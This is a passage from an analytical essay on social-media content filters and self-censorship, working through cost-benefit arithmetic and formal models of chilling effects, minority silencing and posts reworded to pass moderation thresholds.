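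The benefit is nearly as uncertain. If only 5,000 people returned, the platform would break even at a fall of about 0.05% instead of 0.3%. The benefit should also include only people who would not have returned without the filter. Other measures, such as the appeals tested in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026), can reduce abuse too. If similar appeals would have brought back 4,000 of the 10,000 people, the filter adds 30,000 posts rather than 50,000, and the net loss at a 0.5% fall rises to 39,500 posts.

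### Whose posts, and about what?

A net figure gives every post the same weight, so a holiday photo from someone who returned can offset the loss of a patient's warning about a medicine. It also offsets one person's loss with another's gain, even though a stranger's return to writing does not compensate someone who has stopped writing about politics.

A small average loss can also be severe for one subject or group. In the example, onlookers withhold 0.5% of their posts. If a subject such as abortion or a war makes up 2% of what they would write, and all the withheld posts are about it, a quarter of their posts on that subject disappear. Similarly, a net loss of 19,500 posts is barely noticeable across a million users, but if it fell entirely on a minority of 20,000 people, they would lose about a tenth of what they write.

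The people who benefit most from moderation may also be harmed most by its mistakes. In a survey of 3,027 American Twitter users, Jiménez-Durán found that members of minorities were more likely than others to experience harassment, but also more likely to have been sanctioned or reported. Those sanctions may have been justified, but automated services wrongly flag acceptable posts about some identity groups more often than posts about others. A platform should therefore calculate gains and losses separately for each group, because a filter could bring some members of a minority back to the platform while silencing others.

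The consequences of silence also depend on a person's role. Citron and Penney cite a 2019 study of female municipal officials in Finland who had received misogynistic hate speech. Of these, 28% said they had become less willing to make decisions that might provoke online abuse. Counting posts would miss this effect, which may matter more than anything the officials had planned to post.

Alternatively, researchers can let users put their own value on moderation. Jiménez-Durán told half of the Twitter users in the survey that the platform acted on 3.6% of hateful tweets and the other half that it acted on 9.1%. Both figures came from the same sample of tweets, but the second used a stricter definition of hate. Participants then said how much they would have to be paid to give up social media for a week. The averages were $33.70 and $33.60, so expecting more moderation made almost no difference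 to how much they valued social media.

This could mean that the benefits and costs roughly cancel out, or that participants didn't care about a difference of 5.5 percentage points. The survey gave them no information about wrongful removals. It also included only current Twitter users, so it left out anyone who had already quit because of harassment or moderation.

### When harsher penalties fall on more extreme posts

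Formal models can predict who will hold back and how, though they can't supply the missing numbers. In the model of dissent by Daymude and colleagues, this depends on how an authority punishes people. If every infraction carries the same penalty, the people who defy the rules are those with the strongest views, because they have the most to lose by holding back. If the penalty grows with the infraction and the authority misses some of what people say, the strongest dissenters tone down their remarks while milder ones carry on.

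In this second case, the chance that the authority notices a remark with dissent level a is ν + (1 − ν)a, where ν is its level of surveillance, so more extreme remarks are easier to notice. The penalty is ψ(a − τ), where τ is the level the authority tolerates and ψ is its severity. For a person with boldness β, the most dissent worth expressing is

½[τ + (β − νψ)/((1 − ν)ψ)],

as long as this is above τ. With τ = 0.2, β = 0.8, ν = 0.5 and ψ = 1, the limit is 0.4. Someone whose desired dissent is 0.3 breaks the rule and says everything they want to, while someone at 0.9 goes no further than 0.4. A flat penalty of 1 would push both of them back to 0.2.

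Platforms often use graduated penalties, from removing a post to banning an account, so the second case is probably closer to moderation. Daymude and colleagues compare their model with the drop in Wikipedia traffic in 2013 and with a study of Hong Kong Twitter users, who deleted old posts and avoided political topics after a new national security law. These examples fit the model, but they would also fit almost any theory in which people fear punishment.

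The model assumes that people know the authority's policy or can estimate it with some error, but Twitter users' estimates seem to be far off. The median participant in Jiménez-Durán's survey thought the platform acted on 36% of hateful tweets, about four times the higher of the two measured rates. If people overestimate surveillance this much, a lenient filter could cause as much self-censorship as the model predicts for a strict one.

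Researchers could use existing data to test whether the most extreme users tone down their posts more than people just over the limit. They could return to the German tweets from before and after the law on hateful posts, rank users by the toxicity of their 2016 tweets, and measure how each group changed between 2017 and 2018. Ranking users by a separate year's tweets would avoid regression to the mean, but the researchers would still have to allow for tweets that Twitter had removed.

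### Can an accurate filter silence a minority?

Bao and Liu (2025), in *Spiral of Silence*, show how a filter could discourage civil posts even if it removed only toxic ones. Their model divides users into a political majority and a minority. Readers dislike toxic posts, but they also dislike posts from the other side. The value of a post to a reader is

αH + (1 − α)V + a random element,

where H is −1 if the author is from the other side, V is −1 if the post is toxic, and both are otherwise 0. The weight α measures how much readers care about sides. If α is 0.7, a polite post from an opponent scores −0.7 on average and a toxic post from an ally scores −0.3, so readers prefer the rude ally.

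When a filter removes toxic posts, more people see the civil posts that remain. This is good for authors in the majority but can be bad for those in the minority. In a simplified example, suppose 70% of readers belong to the majority, and that one reader in ten likes a post from their own side while one in ten attacks a post from the other side. A minority author with 100 readers gets 3 likes and 7 attacks. If the filter increases the audience to 150, the author gets 4.5 likes and 10.5 attacks on average and may decide to stop posting. A majority author with the same increase in readers goes from 7 likes and 3 attacks to 10.5 likes and 4.5 attacks.

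These authors fear hostility from other users rather than a sanction from the platform, so their silence is not a chilling effect of the filter in the usual sense. It is still a cost of moderation, and making the filter more accurate would not remove it. The prediction also conflicts with the hope that moderation will bring back minorities, though both could happen at once if people who left because of threats return while others tire of a larger audience that is unfriendly but not threatening.

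The model depends on two fairly strong conditions: one side must be much larger, and readers must strongly dislike the other side. Bao and Liu also treat each user as permanently toxic or civil, but some users in Twitter's trial of prompts rewrote offensive replies to make them acceptable. In an extension of the model, showing people more posts from their own side protects minority authors from hostility but gives them a smaller audience. It can also encourage toxic posts within each side.

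Reddit would be a good place to test this, because its communities differ in political balance. Researchers could find communities that tightened their rules, infer users' politics from their activity elsewhere, and count civil posts by each side before and after the change. Bao and Liu's model predicts that civil posts by the minority will fall in lopsided communities but not in balanced ones. If they fell equally in both, general fear of the moderators would be a better explanation.

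### Posts that stop just short of the line

Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation*, model people who reword a post to get past a filter. Each person has an original message, x, but can gain attention by moving it towards a harmful trend, such as election misinformation. Moving further from the original costs more. In one dimension, a person who publishes version z gets

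z − c(z − x)²

if the filter allows it, where c measures how much they mind changing the message. If the filter blocks it, they lose the first term but still pay the cost of any changes. With x = 0.3 and c = 1, they would publish 0.8 without a filter. If the filter blocks everything above 0.6, they publish exactly 0.6.

Ahmadi and colleagues count this as an improvement because 0.6 is closer to the original message than 0.8. Their measure of distortion, the squared distance from the original, falls from 0.25 to 0.09. Someone studying chilling effects would compare the published post with what the person would have published without the filter, and would say that the filter had altered the post. The disagreement is about whether a person who exaggerates to gain attention is expressing their own view.

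A stricter filter makes this difference more important. If the filter blocks everything above 0.2, the person can't publish their original message and publishes one at 0.2 instead. This change doesn't count as distortion in the model, which is built on the assumption that bringing such a message within the guidelines is beneficial. But if the original was lawful and the filter was wrong to block it, the new message is the kind of softened remark that a chilling effect produces.

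The model limits lost speech separately by capping the share of people whose preferred version the filter would block. The platform looks for the filter that reduces distortion most within that limit. Finding the best one is computationally hard even for simple filters, so Ahmadi and colleagues propose an approximate method, which they tested only on synthetic data. They also assume that the platform already knows which trend is harmful and that users know where the filter's boundary lies.

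If users do know the boundary, posts should pile up just below it. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and, based on the surrounding scores, 5,000 posts should fall between 0.78 and 0.80, but 6,200 do. The extra 1,200 would be a rough estimate of how many posts people softened to get past the filter. Platforms that score every post already have the data to check this. A pile-up would also make threshold comparisons unreliable.

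People may be censoring themselves even if scores don't pile up just below the threshold. Most users can't see their scores, so a cautious person may soften their wording until it scores well below the threshold, at 0.5 or 0.3. Rescoring the original and edited replies from Twitter's trial of prompts would show whether people stopped just below the level that triggered a prompt or softened their replies much more than they needed to.
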